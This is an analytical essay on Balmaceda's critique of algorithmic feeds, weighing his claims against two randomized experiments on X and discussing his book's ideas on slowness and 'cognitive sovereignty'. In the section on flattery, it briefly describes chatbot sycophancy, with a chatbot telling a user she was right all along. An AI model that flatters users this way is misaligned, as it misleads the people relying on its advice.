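The algorithm bases its predictions on interactions, and polemical or extreme posts often provoke more interactions than moderate ones. A calm explanation of a pension reform may interest many readers but draw no replies, while an insulting post about the same reform can collect hundreds of angry answers, so the algorithm will show the insulting post to more people. Other companies copied TikTok's system because it was so attractive, "even addictive", and Balmaceda thinks a strictly chronological feed is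 now almost impossible to find.

Balmaceda calls the recommendation algorithm a "black box" because users can't see how it works. He says he doesn't know why he gets a politician's tweet and not one from his friends. In his view, people on the same network can no longer assume that they are talking about the same thing, because each of them is on an island in an archipelago created by these algorithms.

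His account simplifies the history a little. Facebook was ranking posts by predicted interest years before TikTok existed, and Twitter and Instagram adopted ranked feeds in 2016. TikTok's novelty was to fill the main feed with posts from strangers. The term "black box" also covers two different problems. A company may keep its system secret, or the system may be so complicated that even its engineers cannot easily explain a particular result. Disclosure would help with the secrecy, but after Twitter published much of its recommendation code in 2023, an ordinary user still had no practical way to find out why she had been shown a given post.

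The last step of the argument is the weakest. A chronological feed is personal too, because everyone follows different accounts. Two neighbours who followed none of the same accounts would have had entirely different feeds in 2012. If they could still talk about the same events, they probably watched the same television news or followed people who did. A recommendation algorithm could give them more in common by showing both the same popular video. So the move away from chronological order cannot by itself explain the loss of a common world. Balmaceda also needs to claim that ranking reduces the overlap between what different people see.

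### Two experiments on X

Researchers have tested parts of this argument by randomly assigning people to different feeds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to find posts in their feeds that expressed hostility to the other party or support for anti-democratic behaviour, and moved these posts down for some participants and up for others. People who saw fewer of these posts ended up feeling about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more ended up about two points colder.

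The two-point change is small, but the experiment lasted only ten days. It is good evidence for Balmaceda's view that the order of a feed affects how people regard their opponents. It is weaker evidence of the damage done by X's own algorithm, because Piccardi and colleagues did not compare that algorithm with a chronological feed.

Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they assigned almost 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more active on X and shifted towards conservative opinions. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour. Moving users in the opposite direction had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that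 people kept following the conservative activists they had found through the algorithm.

Neither change had a significant effect on hostility between supporters of the two parties. This fits poorly with Balmaceda's account, which would lead one to expect more hostility among people with the ranked feed. However, Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm demoted posts by traditional news media. That may be the best support for Balmaceda's idea of a vanishing common world, because news outlets give strangers something to talk about. Neither team measured whether users still had subjects in common. A direct test would compare how many people saw the same stories under each kind of feed.

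Balmaceda also told Política Argentina that X promises users a choice of feed but does not keep the promise. The second experiment showed that in 2023 the two settings differed enough to change some people's opinions, so either X has altered them since or he overstated the point.

### Flattery, slowness and "cognitive sovereignty"

*Los últimos humanos* also argues, according to the publisher's description, that people have turned their lives into a race in which they must monetise or display every second. The description attributes part of the harm to "algorithmic sycophancy". In AI research, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them, even when they are wrong. Balmaceda and colleagues apply the word more widely, to digital services that protect their users from every discomfort. They think a life without friction or delay leaves people less capable of wonder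 and of really meeting one another.

This does not fit easily with the argument about feeds. If platforms thrive on polemic, they can hardly also be removing conflict from people's lives. The two complaints are compatible if they concern different experiences. Someone can spend an evening furious at strangers on X, then ask a chatbot for advice and hear that she was right all along. She doesn't have to work through a disagreement with a person she knows in either case. That would be an interesting thesis, and more precise than the claim that technology has made life too smooth.

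The authors call themselves "the last humans" because they see their generation as the last to remember life before digital technology and the first to decide whether to give in to complete automation. Their remedy includes a right to boredom and respect for imperfection. Balmaceda also defends slowness and, as an act of resistance, what Política Argentina calls "cognitive sovereignty". How he defines that term is unconfirmed, but he presumably means keeping control of one's attention and judgment, since the authors object to people handing over their desires and their will to systems that never rest. For example, a reader might choose what to read before opening an app, or work out an opinion before asking a chatbot for one.

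Such habits are sensible, but they put the burden on individuals. Balmaceda and colleagues raised the main objection themselves in 2022, when they wrote that being disconnected from one's phone had become a luxury only certain people could afford. A delivery rider who gets his orders through an app can't slow down without losing income. For him, a right to boredom would require protections such as limits on working hours or on how apps penalise workers who log off. It is unconfirmed whether the book proposes any such protections, or whether any reviews of it have been published.
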